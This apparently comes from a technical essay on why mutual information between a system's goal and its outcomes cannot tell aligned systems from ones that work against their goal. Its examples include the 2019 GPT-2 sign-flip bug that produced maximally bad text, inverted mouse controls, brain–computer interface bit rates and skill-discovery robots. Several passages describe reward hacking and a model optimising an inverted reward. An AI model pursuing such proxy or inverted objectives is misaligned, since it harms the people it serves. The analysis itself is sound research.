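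The mirror image is also the worst that a robot scoring 3 bits can do on this track. The distance from request to stop is at most the distance from the request to the middle of the track plus the distance from the middle to the stop. If each station is the stop for exactly one request, these two distances each average 2, so the mean distance from request to stop cannot exceed 4. To do more damage, the robot has to stop at the ends more often, which lowers its score.

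| Track | Robot | I(G;S) | Mean distance | Distance expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | Stops at the right station | 3 bits | 0 | 2 |
| Circle | Minimiser | 3 bits | 4 | 2 |
| Line | Stops at the right station | 3 bits | 0 | 2.625 |
| Line | Mirror image | 3 bits | 4 | 2.625 |
| Line | Minimiser | 1 bit | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| Line | Stops at station 1 or 6 | 1 bit | 1 | 2.75 |

The last column varies because it keeps each robot's own stopping frequencies. The robot in the last row pursues its goal, but its sensor detects only which half of the track the request came from. It goes to station 1 for the lower half and station 6 for the upper half, so it is never more than two steps off. It has the same score as the minimiser, whose stops are a relabeling of its own, with 7 in place of 1 and 0 in place of 6.

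A minimiser can even score higher than a maximiser. Suppose the robot on the straight track has to take a leaking battery as far as possible from the worker who reports it. Utility is now the distance between the battery and the worker. The obedient robot takes the battery to whichever end of the track is farther from the worker and scores 1 bit. A robot that always leaves the battery at the worker's feet scores 3 bits.

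### A saboteur with several ways to fail

So far each goal has had a single worst outcome. A courier who serves four houses and deliberately misdelivers every parcel has three equally bad destinations for each one, and his score depends on how he chooses among them. If he always sends parcels for each address to the same wrong house, with a different house for each address, he scores 2 bits, as with the misprinted map. If he picks one of the three wrong houses at random each time, the address leaves log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits of uncertainty about the destination. All four destinations are still equally common, so he scores 2 − 1.585 = 0.415 bits.

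When a parcel from a courier who always fails arrives at house A, the observer knows that it was not addressed to A. At most three addresses remain possible, which leaves at most 1.585 of the original 2 bits of uncertainty. Every minimiser in this example therefore scores between 0.415 and 2 bits.

With n equally common addresses, the random saboteur scores log₂ [n/(n − 1)] bits, which is 0.152 for ten addresses and 0.014 for a hundred. The score falls as n grows, and so does the harm relative to chance. A courier who guesses among a hundred houses is right only 1 percent of the time, so one who is never right does little worse. The courier with a fixed wrong assignment does the same harm, but his score rises with n, to 6.64 bits for a hundred addresses.

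A low score does not identify a saboteur either. A well-meaning courier might be unable to read the address but know, for each parcel, one house that is wrong. He picks at random among the other three and is right a third of the time. Each address leads him to avoid a different house, as it does for the random saboteur, so he also scores 0.415 bits.

| Courier | Share of parcels at the right address | I(G;S) |
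|---|---|---|
| Follows a fixed wrong assignment | 0 | 2 bits |
| Picks a wrong house at random | 0 | 0.415 bits |
| Rules out one wrong house, then guesses | 1/3 | 0.415 bits |
| Usually finds the right house, otherwise picks a wrong one at random | about 0.61 | about 0.415 bits |

### Why every anti-aligned system has a well-meaning double

If the number of outcomes is finite, every system that does worse than chance has exactly the same score as some system that does better than chance. The relabeled versions of a system all have the same score and on average do no better or worse than chance, so if one performs below its chance level, at least one other must perform above its own. An anti-aligned system may still score lower than the aligned one, tie with it or, as with the battery, score higher.

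In an extreme case, the minimiser does not fall below chance. Suppose the courier can also throw parcels into the river, and that this is the worst outcome for every address. The minimiser throws them all in. Its outcome never varies, so it scores zero and performs exactly at chance level, but here chance level is the worst possible performance. A courier who leaves every parcel safely at the depot also scores zero.

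### Inverted goals and inverted outcomes

The tie holds more generally when the score compares one goal with another than when it compares goals with outcomes. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) measure the mutual information between a designer's true reward function and the proxy that an agent maximises. Negating a reward function is always a one-to-one relabelling, because negating it again restores the original. A proxy that is the exact negative of the true reward therefore carries all the information about it, whatever the task.

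Marklund and colleagues note that an agent with this proxy would typically do far worse than one that maximises a reward function unrelated to the true one. Their main result is that, under their assumptions, a safe proxy must contain a minimum amount of information. The inverted proxy easily reaches any such minimum, so reaching it does not guarantee safety.

On the straight track, the two comparisons give different results for a robot whose goal is to get as far as possible from the requested station. This goal carries 3 bits about the request, but the robot's stops carry only 1. Like the gardener with the opposite goal, the robot meets the first of Young's conditions, I(H;A) ≈ H(H). Unlike the gardener, it fails the second, I(A;B) ≈ H(A), because its behaviour reveals only a third of the information in its goal. This failure does not show that the robot is anti-aligned, because the obedient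 robot with the leaking battery fails the same condition by the same amount.

### The sign error at OpenAI in 2019

This matters in practice because at least one language model has accidentally been trained in exactly the wrong direction. Training usually pushes a system at least roughly in the intended direction, and nobody tries to build a minimiser. Marklund and colleagues concentrate on less extreme failures, in which the agent does no worse than with an unrelated objective.

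Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, describe the accident, which happened at OpenAI during early work on training language models with human judgements. The researchers used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. In one task, the model continued short excerpts from books, and people chose the most "positive and happy" of four continuations. The researchers fitted a reward function r to these choices and then trained the model to maximise

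R(x,y) = r(x,y) − β log [π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)]

Here x is the excerpt, y is the continuation, π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to y, and ρ(y|x) is the probability that the original model gives to y. The last term, the KL penalty, discourages the model from drifting away from natural language, and β sets the penalty's strength.

While reorganising the code, the researchers introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues explain that this alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. Their account fits the penalty having been reversed twice. Reversing all of R would reward unnatural text as well as unhappy text, and reversing the penalty again would restore its proper effect. In that case the model was in effect maximising −r(x,y) − β log [π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)], which favours fluent text that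 people would rate as badly as possible.

The instructions had told people to treat sexually explicit content as strongly negative and never to choose it, even if it was cheerful. The model soon wrote only such content, however innocent the excerpt. Ziegler and colleagues call the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output". With the correct signs, the same method worked well. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that people preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88 percent of the time on this task.

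The researchers were asleep while the model trained and noticed the problem only after training ended. They suggested a safeguard modelled on the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, which lets workers stop the production line. With such a safeguard, anyone rating the model's output could have halted the training.

The incident is old, involved a small model and came from a programming error, so it isn't evidence of how often inversions happen today. Nobody calculated mutual information, and the score would have been zero whatever the model wrote, because there was only one intended goal, positive sentiment. But suppose the researchers had trained the model for many styles with the same bug, and the raters had rejected explicit text in all of them. The worst continuation would then have been much the same for every style, as the river is for every parcel. The inverted model's score would have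 been close to zero, like that of a harmless model that always writes the same bland sentence.

A sign can also be wrong for only some actions. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* includes a test problem with eight actions. The true reward function gives a weight of −0.1 to the features behind two of the actions, but the learned one gives them +0.4. The functions agree about the features behind the other six, yet a system that maximises the learned reward favours the two with the wrong sign. The example is artificial, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. It weakens the distinction between imperfect and inverted systems, because a reward function that is mostly right can still lead a system to the actions it gets wrong.

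## An experiment in which maximising information produced inverted controls

A programming error caused the language model at OpenAI to work against its goal. In a later experiment with computer mice, the code worked as intended, but some controls were still inverted because the training maximised a score that can be as high for inverted controls as for normal ones. In *First Contact*, Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) ran this experiment to find out whether an interface can learn to serve its users without any information about what they want. An interface here is anything that translates a person's signals into a machine's actions, such as software that moves an artificial hand in response to electrical activity in the muscles.

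Designers usually work out such a translation by hand, ask users which signal should mean which action, or ask them to rate the results. Reddy and colleagues wanted a method that needs none of this. They motivate it with a thought experiment in which aliens send us messages, but we don't know what the aliens want, which responses they would find natural or how to read their reactions.

### The objective and its two parts

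At each step, the user sees the current state of the world, s, and gives a command, x. The interface responds with an action, and the world moves to its next state, s′. The objective is the sum of two quantities:

R = I(s;x) + I(x;s′|s)

The second term measures control. It is the information the command carries about the next state once the current state is known, and it is high if different commands have different effects. Reddy and colleagues point out that many interfaces score equally on this term. If someone randomly permutes the keys of a keyboard, each key still produces a different character, so the control term stays the same, although the new layout would probably be much less intuitive.

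The first term, H(x) − H(x|s), is supposed to break the tie. H(x|s) measures how noisy the user's commands are in a given state, so more noise lowers the term. The method assumes that people give noisier commands on an unintuitive interface because they get confused, act at random under time pressure or try one command after another. H(x) rewards a wide variety of commands, which rules out an interface so frustrating that the user always gives the same one.

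Adding the two terms gives:

R = [H(x) − H(x|s)] + [H(x|s) − H(x|s,s′)] = H(x) − H(x|s,s′) = I(x;(s,s′))

The noise, H(x|s), appears twice, with opposite signs, so it cancels. This weakens the argument for the tie-breaker. Suppose a keyboard has only four keys, a, s, d and f, and the state is the text so far. A fluent typist writes "asdf" over and over, so the text determines the next key. A confused typist hits the four keys at random.

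| Typist | I(s;x) | I(x;s′\|s) | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "asdf" over and over | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Hits keys at random | 0 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |

Confusion lowers the total only if it narrows the range of commands or if the next state no longer shows which command the user gave. The latter happens with real interfaces. For example, many different commands leave a cursor at the edge of the screen where it is.

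The estimate of R may also favour regular behaviour. Reddy and colleagues calculate a lower bound by training a neural network to distinguish real pairs of command and state change from ones with a randomly substituted command. To avoid keeping the user waiting, they stop after 1,000 training steps, long before the network has learned all it could. Regular behaviour may therefore score higher simply because the network learns it faster.

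### Tests on recorded data

Reddy and colleagues first applied the score to recordings from four earlier studies, which cover more than 540,000 time steps in five domains. Users typed by looking at one of eight buttons, steered a simulated robot arm with their eyes to flip a light switch or reach for a bottle, or played the video game Lunar Lander with a keyboard (two separate datasets). In each study, users tried at least two interfaces, one of which adapted to help them, and the recordings included the true reward, a measure of how well they did.

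The score predicted the true reward in four of the five domains, and the average Spearman's rank correlation was 0.43, on a scale from −1 to +1. In each domain, the interface with the highest average score also had the highest average reward. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a domain could have as few as two interfaces.

In one of the Lunar Lander datasets, the correlation was at first strongly negative. The assistant in that study kept players from crashing by ignoring many of their commands, so the commands had little influence on the next state and the score was low. But a player who hasn't crashed can still influence where the craft eventually lands. Reddy and colleagues replaced the next state in the formula with a later one, and the correlation became positive at a gap of 1,000 steps, the maximum length of a game.

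Reddy and colleagues could tell that the longer gap was better because they had the true rewards for comparison. A designer without those rewards would have to know in advance whether a command concerns the next moment or the end of the task, a requirement the researchers call the primary limitation on the method's generality.

The recordings also provide little evidence about inversion. They come from interfaces that people built to help, so most of them probably lie on the right-hand side of the U-shaped curve, where more information goes with more success.

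### Twelve users and a rotated mouse

In the main experiment, 12 participants each had to move a cursor from the centre of a screen to a target at a random position. The mouse's position set the cursor's velocity, but the interface first rotated the command by a fixed angle, the only parameter it had to learn. At 0 degrees the cursor moved as the user indicated, at 90 degrees it moved sideways, and at 180 degrees it moved the opposite way.

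In one phase, each participant tried five random angles, with ten attempts at each. In another, the method chose the angles. It measured the score over ten attempts, fitted a statistical model of how the score depends on the angle, and used the model to pick the next angle. It tried at most 30 angles per participant, the first five at random. Reddy and colleagues varied the order of the two phases so that practice and fatigue would not favour either.

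The true reward was the negative of the average distance to the target. After less than 30 minutes of training each, participants scored much higher on it than with random angles, and came close to a simulated controller that always heads straight for the target. Across users and angles, the rank correlation between score and true reward was 0.87.

The final angle, however, tended to be close to either 0 or 180 degrees, so some participants ended up with a normal mouse and others with an inverted one. Reddy and colleagues plot the 12 final angles but do not report each group's performance separately. The correlation suggests that the users with inverted mice did well too, since failures at 180 degrees would have weakened it by combining high scores with low rewards. The data are public, so others could check this.

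Participants' descriptions of their strategies are consistent with this. One imagined doing the opposite of the usual movement when the rotation was 180 degrees, and found 90 degrees hardest. Another found angles near 0 or 180 degrees easier than those near 90 or 270. Three others said they eventually pointed straight at the target or stopped noticing any rotation, so they had probably ended up with a normal mouse.

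The questionnaire results were less clear. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the trained interface 5.83 on average for improving over time and the random ones 3.33. They rated the trained interface 4.75 and the random ones 4.17 for responding to their input as they expected, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The method settled on 0 and 180 degrees, and not on 90, because users' commands changed with the angle. For a fixed set of commands, every rotation just relabels the cursor's movements, so all angles would have the same score, apart from effects at the edges of the screen and errors in the estimate. But at awkward angles, users wandered off, oscillated around the target or got stuck at the edge. These difficulties broke most of the ties by separating easy interfaces from hard ones, which favoured 180 degrees as well as 0 because an inverted mouse is fairly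 easy to use.

Another experiment had no familiar controls to invert. Reddy played Lunar Lander with hand gestures, which a webcam recorded as the distances from the thumb to the other four fingertips. The interface had eight learnable parameters. After 200 games, Reddy usually avoided crashing and occasionally landed. The final interface could not fire the left thruster without the main engine, but Reddy could still bring the craft down upright by alternating between the two sides. Nobody has a firm expectation about which finger should fire which thruster, so many ways of assigning gestures to thrusters would work equally well for a player who can learn them.

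### When the user can compensate

Suppose the targets lie in eight equally common directions and the user aims without error. Progress is the share of each movement that leads towards the target, which is the cosine of the angle between the movement and the target's direction.

| Rotation | Information between target and movement | Progress if the user points at the target | Progress if the user compensates |
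|---|---|---|---|
| 0 degrees | 3 bits | 1 | 1 |
| 90 degrees | 3 bits | 0 | 1 |
| 180 degrees | 3 bits | −1 | 1 |

Users who compensate relabel their commands to undo the interface's relabeling. This is possible only because a rotation loses no information. If the interface ignored the user, no choice of commands would help. A user who can learn is therefore hurt much more by lost information than by an inversion, so mutual information is a reasonable objective for this kind of interface.

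The experiment is evidence that maximising information can lead to inverted controls, with human users and without a bug. The interface alone did the opposite of what the commands would normally mean, but the participants still reached their targets. Because the interface and its user together achieved the goal, the experiment is not an example of an anti-aligned system in the sense used here.

The result would have been different if users had always pointed straight at the target. Their commands would not have depended on the angle, so all angles would have scored the same, apart from the effects of edges and estimation. The method would have chosen one more or less at random. Half of all angles move the cursor away from the target, and the average progress over all angles is zero.

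People can compensate only if they can see the result, give a different command and recover from the first few mistakes. The participants had ten attempts at each angle, but a driver whose steering wheel suddenly works in reverse may not get a second attempt. The sender whose courier uses the misprinted map could learn to write "A" on parcels for B. If the sender were a shop's computer that printed every customer's true address, the parcels would keep going to the wrong houses. Some goals exist only in writing, such as those in a will, and the people who wrote them can no longer reword them.

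People may reasonably refuse to adapt even when they could. The robots that Chen and colleagues tested in 2026 take instructions in ordinary language. If a robot always swapped two tasks, a user could learn to ask for the bowl to get the oven closed. Few people would accept this as a working robot, and a visitor who didn't know about the swap would get the wrong result.

Users also cannot adapt to a system that opposes their goal and not just their command. An inverted mouse reverses whatever direction it receives, so a user can get the right movement by giving the opposite command. This would not work with a system that infers which target the user wants and then avoids it, because a misleading command would not change the inference. Similarly, an owner could outwit the gardener whose goal is opposite to theirs only if that gardener took requests at face value.

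### Information transfer rates in brain–computer interfaces

The same tie occurs in a standard measure for brain–computer interfaces, devices that let people control a machine with their brain signals. McFarland, Sarnacki and Wolpaw (2003), in *Brain–computer interface (BCI) operation*, give the number of bits per selection as

B = log₂ N + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂ [(1 − P)/(N − 1)]

N is the number of targets and P is the probability of selecting the right one. Dividing B by the time per selection gives the information transfer rate. The formula is often called Wolpaw's formula, although McFarland and colleagues attribute it to an earlier book by Pierce. B equals the mutual information between the intended and the selected target if all targets are equally common and errors are spread evenly across the wrong targets.

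The measure lets researchers weigh accuracy against the number of options. A device with two targets and 95 percent accuracy transmits 0.71 bits per selection, slightly more than the 0.64 bits from one with four targets and 70 percent accuracy. McFarland and colleagues had eight people steer a cursor to a target with their brain rhythms, and varied the number of targets from two to five. Accuracy fell as the number of targets rose, but six of the eight transmitted the most bits per minute with four targets.

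With two targets and an accuracy of zero, the formula gives 1 + 0 + log₂ 1 = 1 bit, the same as for perfect accuracy. With more targets, a device that is always wrong scores lower than one that is always right, as with the courier who picks a wrong house at random.

| Targets | Bits at 100% accuracy | Accuracy expected by chance | Bits at chance | Bits at 0% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 0 | 1 |
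| 4 | 2 | 25% | 0 | 0.415 |
| 40 | 5.32 | 2.5% | 0 | 0.037 |

*A 40-Class SSVEP Speller Dataset* (2025), which contains recordings from a brain-controlled speller with 40 options, still uses the formula. The problem is negligible with that many options.

The assumption about errors matters more when a device makes the same mistakes every time. *Performance assessment in brain-computer interface-based augmentative and alternative communication* (2013), a review of such measures, warns that violating this assumption can produce unexpected results. For example, Wolpaw's formula would give the courier with the misprinted map 0.415 bits instead of his actual 2 bits. It would give zero bits to a courier who always serves one address correctly and rotates the other three, although his destination also always identifies the address he was given.

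One way researchers have dealt with below-chance accuracy is to set the information transfer rate to zero. In *Effect of Distracting Background Speech in an Auditory Brain–Computer Interface*, Fernández-Rodríguez, Ron-Angevin and colleagues (2021) asked 11 people to choose among four tones by paying attention to one of them, in some conditions while a voice talked in the background. Average accuracy was between 32 and 42 percent, not far above the 25 percent expected by chance. Each person made only 16 selections per condition, and someone guessing would score below 25 percent about 40 percent of the time. Wolpaw's formula would count such bad luck as transmitted information, so the researchers set the rate to zero whenever accuracy was 25 percent or lower.

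Hill, Häuser and Schalk (2014), in *A general method for assessing brain–computer interface performance and its limitations*, make the rate negative instead. With P₀ as the success rate expected by chance and t as the average time per attempt, their measure is

sign(P − P₀) × [P log₂ (P/P₀) + (1 − P) log₂ ((1 − P)/(1 − P₀))] / t

If P₀ is 1/N, the part in square brackets equals Wolpaw's formula. The sign is +1 above chance and −1 below, so a two-target device that is always wrong now gets −1 bit per selection. Hill and colleagues' formula also works for tasks without a fixed list of targets, such as catching falling objects with a cursor. For these tasks, they estimate P₀ by simulating random movements with the same size and smoothness as the user's.

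They justify the negative sign by assuming that nobody can arbitrarily recode the targets. If a user means "left" and the device selects "right", that counts as an error, even if swapping the two would make the device perfect. The participants with inverted mice did this recoding mentally. A negative rate therefore describes how a device performs as it is, and mutual information how well it could perform once someone has learned its code.

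Other measures in the field also depend on which selections were right. Cohen's kappa rescales accuracy so that chance is 0 and perfection is 1, which makes it negative below chance, as Hochschule Rhein-Waal's *BCI Classification Performance Calculator* notes. The practical bit rate, which the 2013 review also lists, is zero unless accuracy exceeds 50 percent, however many targets there are. This threshold makes sense for someone who has to delete every wrong letter, because at 50 percent accuracy mistakes offset correct letters on average. *Advancing ITR as a standard metric for real-time BCI performance assessment* proposes a variant of the transfer rate that penalises delay and low accuracy.

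None of these corrections is universal. *Symbiotic brain-machine drawing via visual brain-computer interfaces* (2026) compares images that people draw with their brain signals with the intended images. If p is the share of matching pixels, the score per pixel is

p log₂ (2p) + (1 − p) log₂ [2(1 − p)]

This is Wolpaw's formula for two targets, so a picture with every pixel wrong, like the negative of a black-and-white photograph, gets the same score as a perfect copy. People can often recognise a drawing from its negative, so here too the person may be able to compensate. The formula also assumes that both colours are equally common. If the lines cover a tenth of the intended drawing, a blank sheet matches 90 percent of the pixels and scores 0.53 bits per pixel, although it carries no information about the drawing.

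## How much goal achievement a bit buys

A system can score high on mutual information and still serve its goal badly, even if it never does the opposite of what people want. The measure weights every bit about the goal equally, although some bits matter far more than others.

### A pharmacy robot with eight choices to get right

Suppose a robot packs orders in a pharmacy, and each order consists of eight choices between two options. One choice decides which medicine the patient gets. The other seven concern the packaging, such as the colour of the box or the size of the print. The two options in each choice are equally common and the choices are independent, so the goal has an entropy of 8 bits. The right medicine earns 93 points and each correct packaging detail earns 1. A perfect order earns 100 points, and a random one earns 50 on average.

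| Robot | I(G;S) | Goal achievement | Points above chance per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets everything right | 8 bits | 100 | 6.25 |
| Gets the medicine right, packs at random | 1 bit | 96.5 | 46.5 |
| Gets the packaging right, picks the medicine at random | 7 bits | 53.5 | 0.5 |
| Gets the packaging right, always picks the wrong medicine | 8 bits | 7 | −5.4 |
| Engraves the order on a plaque, picks everything at random | 8 bits | 50 | 0 |

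A pharmacist who chose the robot with the higher score would buy the one that picks the medicine at random (7 bits) over the one that always gets it right (1 bit), even though neither robot inverts what patients want. The fourth robot combines both problems, because it always gives patients the packaging they want and the wrong medicine.

For the first four robots, which handle each choice separately, both quantities are sums over the eight choices. If qᵢ is the probability of getting choice i right and wᵢ is the number of points it is worth, then

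I(G;S) = Σ [1 + qᵢ log₂ qᵢ + (1 − qᵢ) log₂ (1 − qᵢ)]

goal achievement = Σ wᵢ qᵢ

The first formula sums eight copies of the U-shaped curve for two goals and does not include the points, so a correct medicine and a correct box colour each add 1 bit.

This matters most when a system can't do everything. Suppose the robot has time to read only seven of the eight choices. If it skips a detail of the packaging, it earns 99.5 points, and if it skips the name of the medicine, it earns 53.5. The mutual information is 7 bits either way. If the name of the medicine is the hardest choice to read, training that rewards only mutual information will probably teach the robot to skip it.

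The last robot gets a perfect score because the plaque is part of the outcome, and anyone who reads it knows the whole order. A software agent can also get a perfect score without any trick, before it has done any work, if it keeps a log that repeats the user's request and the observer counts the log as part of the outcome. The observer could leave out plaques and logs, but would then have to judge which parts of the outcome people care about.

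### Scrambling the order to find the bits that matter

Another way to show that the plaque is misleading is to scramble the order before the robot reads it and see whether the patients do worse. *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (Kolchinsky and Wolpert, 2018) builds a theory on this kind of comparison. It studies physical systems, such as living things, that have information about their surroundings. Ordinary measures such as mutual information count what the paper calls syntactic information. Semantic information is the part that the system needs to continue existing.

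To separate semantic from syntactic information, Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine scrambling some or all of the correlations between a system and its environment and leaving everything else the same. A viability function chosen by the researcher measures how well the system survives. The value of information is the viability with the correlations intact minus the viability with all of them scrambled. Dividing it by the number of bits gives a value per bit. Semantic efficiency is the share of the syntactic information that is semantic.

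The pharmacy robot's survival isn't at stake, but we can use points in place of viability. Scrambling the whole order then brings every robot in the table to 50 points. The perfect robot loses 50 points, so each of its 8 bits contributes 6.25 points. The robot with the plaque loses nothing, so its 8 bits contribute nothing. The robot that always picks the wrong medicine gains 43 points, so it does better without the information in the order.

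Partial scrambling shows which bits matter. Suppose a robot always picks the right medicine, packs it at random and engraves the order on a plaque. It gets 8 bits and earns 96.5 points. Scrambling the seven choices about packaging changes nothing, while scrambling the medicine lowers the score by 46.5 points. Only one of the eight bits matters, so semantic efficiency is 1/8.

This method detects both wasted and harmful bits, but only because the viability function (here, the points) already defines which outcomes are good. Kolchinsky and Wolpert state that their definition depends on this function, the measure of syntactic information and the method of intervention. The results also depend on where the researcher draws the line between system and environment.

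### Robots that learn to pose instead of walk

Researchers who train robots to maximise mutual information have met the same problem in practice. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Skill discovery is a form of it without a task. Before each attempt, a computer draws a random label z, called a skill, and the robot may act differently for each label. A second neural network, the discriminator, sees the robot's state s and gives each label a probability q(z|s). DIAYN, a method by Eysenbach and co-workers, rewards the robot with

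r = log₂ q(z|s) − log₂ p(z)

The average of this reward is a lower bound on the mutual information between skills and states. Researchers hope the robot will learn a variety of skills, such as walking in different directions, that it can later use for real tasks.

With eight equally common skills, −log₂ p(z) is 3 bits, so the reward reaches 3 bits if the discriminator always recognises the skill. The robot could get all 3 bits by walking to eight different places, or by standing still and bending one leg at eight slightly different angles.

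*Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2022) argues that robots usually take the second route. Scaling every movement down leaves mutual information unchanged, as any invertible transformation does, so the objective has infinitely many optima, and training tends to find the easiest one. DIAYN taught a simulated four-legged robot called Ant to adopt different postures in place, but not to walk.

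Park and colleagues also measured how far the robots' final states were from their initial ones. For Ant and for HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, DIAYN and another information-based method, DADS, produced smaller changes than random movements did. The researchers attribute this to still robots being more predictable, which makes their skills easier to recognise. This is strong evidence, because training on the objective did worse on this measure than no training.

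In another test, the HalfCheetah robot had to jump over hurdles using skills it had already learned. Both information-based methods did worse after training on the score for 2 million practice episodes than after 500,000.

The remedy that Park and colleagues propose, called LSD, replaces mutual information with an objective that takes distance into account:

J = average of (φ(s_T) − φ(s₀))·z, where ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ for all states x and y

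Here s₀ and s_T are the first and last states of an attempt, and φ is a learned map from states to the space of skills. The condition on the right, a Lipschitz constraint, prevents φ from stretching distances, so the robot can raise J only by changing its state a lot, in a direction that depends on the skill.

For example, take a robot on a straight line with two equally common skills, z = −1 and z = +1.

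| Behaviour | Mutual information | Largest possible J |
|---|---|---|
| Moves 1 millimetre left or right | 1 bit | 0.001 |
| Walks 10 metres left or right | 1 bit | 10 |
| Walks 10 metres, with left and right swapped | 1 bit | 10 |

The last row shows that J corrects only one of the two defects. If the robot swaps left and right, flipping the sign of φ keeps J the same. This is harmless in skill discovery because nobody has decided what the labels should mean.

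On Ant and on a simulated humanoid, LSD covered more of the available ground than earlier methods, including versions in which the researchers limited the discriminator's input to the robot's position. Park and colleagues also report a simpler test, in which a point moves around a plane and has 100 steps to reach a random goal. All the methods were trained on episodes of only ten steps. The table gives the share of goals reached, averaged over eight runs.

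| Largest distance to the goal along each axis | LSD | DIAYN | DIAYN variant with a fixed starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 40 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| 80 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The comparison with random movements is better evidence than these figures that information-based training favours small differences. The DIAYN variant reached every goal in the region where it had trained, so it had learned to move around. It failed farther out because its way of choosing a skill for a goal did not extend to unfamiliar places.

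### Which distance to use, and whether distance is the reason

*Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2023) notes that maximising straight-line distance, as LSD does, can also lead to trivial behaviour. It therefore proposes a learned distance that gives more weight to changes that are hard to bring about.

Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, measure distance in time instead. The temporal distance between two states is the smallest number of steps that the robot needs to get from one to the other. Their objective is

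I_W(S;Z) = W(p(s,z), p(s)p(z))

Like mutual information, the Wasserstein dependency measure compares the actual joint distribution of skills and states with the one they would have if they were independent. It measures the difference between the two by the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. The measure therefore grows when the skills lead to states that are farther apart.

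Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods in five simulated environments. In two of them, a four-legged robot and a humanoid saw only small camera images, and METRA was the only method that taught them to move in various directions. LSD failed there because the straight-line distance between two images is a poor measure of how far apart the places they show are. METRA also did best, or nearly best, on five later tasks that used the learned skills.

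Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) question whether the distance explains this success. In *Can a MISL Fly?*, they show that the part of METRA that learns to represent states approximately maximises a lower bound on mutual information. They replaced that part with such a bound and got the same performance on Ant. Their own method, contrastive successor features, does not use the Wasserstein distance and roughly matched METRA on most of six tasks.

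However, the robot in this method doesn't maximise mutual information either. The bound on mutual information has two terms, and Zheng and colleagues removed one from the robot's reward because it seemed to discourage exploration. When they put it back, so that the robot maximised the bound itself, the robot failed to discover skills. The method also depended heavily on comparing movements and skills through a dot product, as LSD and METRA do, and three alternatives performed very badly. The two sides therefore disagree about why METRA works, but both sides' experiments suggest that raising mutual information alone is not enough.

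More recent work mostly agrees that mutual information has this defect and now studies the limits of objectives based on distance. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (Rho, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) repeats the point that minor differences can fully maximise mutual information, as long as the discriminator can tell them apart. But behaviours can also be far apart in many ways, most of them useless. In the paper's experiment, a humanoid with 69 separately controlled movements, trained with METRA, moved its arms, legs, torso and head independently and at random.

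Rho and colleagues returned to an information-based objective, but first trained the discriminator on 20 recordings of human movements, such as walking, running and punching. Each recording got its own direction in the space of skills before the robot moved. The robot then learned to imitate the recordings and vary them. Its objective was still close to DIAYN's, so the improvement came mainly from the examples of what people consider a meaningful movement.

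*COLLIE* (2026) describes other recent methods that add prior knowledge in this way, including some that encourage skills to agree with human values. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) also states that information-based methods can limit how many states a robot reaches. Both statements summarize the field rather than report new tests.

A low score can similarly mislead when researchers use it to prevent side effects. One method, DUSDi, trains a robot so that each skill affects a chosen part of the world, and penalises mutual information between the skill and everything else. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) argues that this penalty does not explicitly minimise side effects. For example, if a robot knocks over the same vase whichever skill it uses, the state of the vase carries no information about the skill, so the penalty is zero.

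### The fewest bits that a success rate requires

A bit of mutual information may not improve goal achievement at all, but a system needs a minimum number of bits to achieve a goal that varies. Rate–distortion theory studies the smallest number of bits needed to keep the average loss below a given level. For a courier who either succeeds or fails, deriving a bound takes only three steps.

1. Take the table of probabilities p(g,s) and a second table with the probabilities p(g)p(s), which would apply if outcomes were independent of the goal. Mutual information is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two tables, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another.
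2. In each table, add up all the cells in which the parcel reaches the right house, and all those in which it does not. The first table gives the success rate q and the failure rate 1 − q. The second gives the chance level c and 1 − c.
3. Merging cells can't increase the KL divergence, which is another form of the data processing inequality. Therefore

I(G;S) ≥ d(q‖c) = q log₂ (q/c) + (1 − q) log₂ [(1 − q)/(1 − c)]

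With two equally common addresses and two possible destinations, c is 1/2, and a success rate of 90 percent requires at least 0.531 bits. The courier who is right 90 percent of the time for each house has exactly 0.531 bits of mutual information between address and destination, so this minimum cannot be raised.

With four equally common addresses, c is 1/4, and a success rate of 90 percent requires at least 1.37 bits. Wolpaw's formula for brain–computer interfaces gives the same number for four targets. The formula therefore gives a minimum, which is why it yielded 0.415 bits for the courier with the misprinted map when the actual mutual information was 2 bits.

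However, if 97 percent of parcels go to the same house, a courier who always drives there needs no information to succeed 97 percent of the time. The chance level for his behaviour is also 97 percent, so the bound is zero.

The pharmacy robot earns points for eight separate choices, and the cheapest way to reach a given total is to spend the bits where they earn most. At the optimum, another small fraction of a bit would earn the same number of points whichever choice the robot spent it on. This gives the following minimum scores:

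| Goal achievement | 50 | 90 | 96.5 | 99 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest bits required | 0 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 3.86 | 8 |

The robot earns 99 points with 3.86 bits by always picking the right medicine and getting each detail of the packaging right six times out of seven. The first 0.63 bits can add 40 points, while the last point takes more than 4 further bits.

A robot needs a score of at least 0.63 bits to average 90 points, so a robot with a score of 0.5 bits can't do it. Reversing all eight choices turns 90 points into 10 without changing the score in bits, so a robot that averages 10 points must also have at least 0.63 bits. A score of 8 bits is compatible with any average from 0 to 100.

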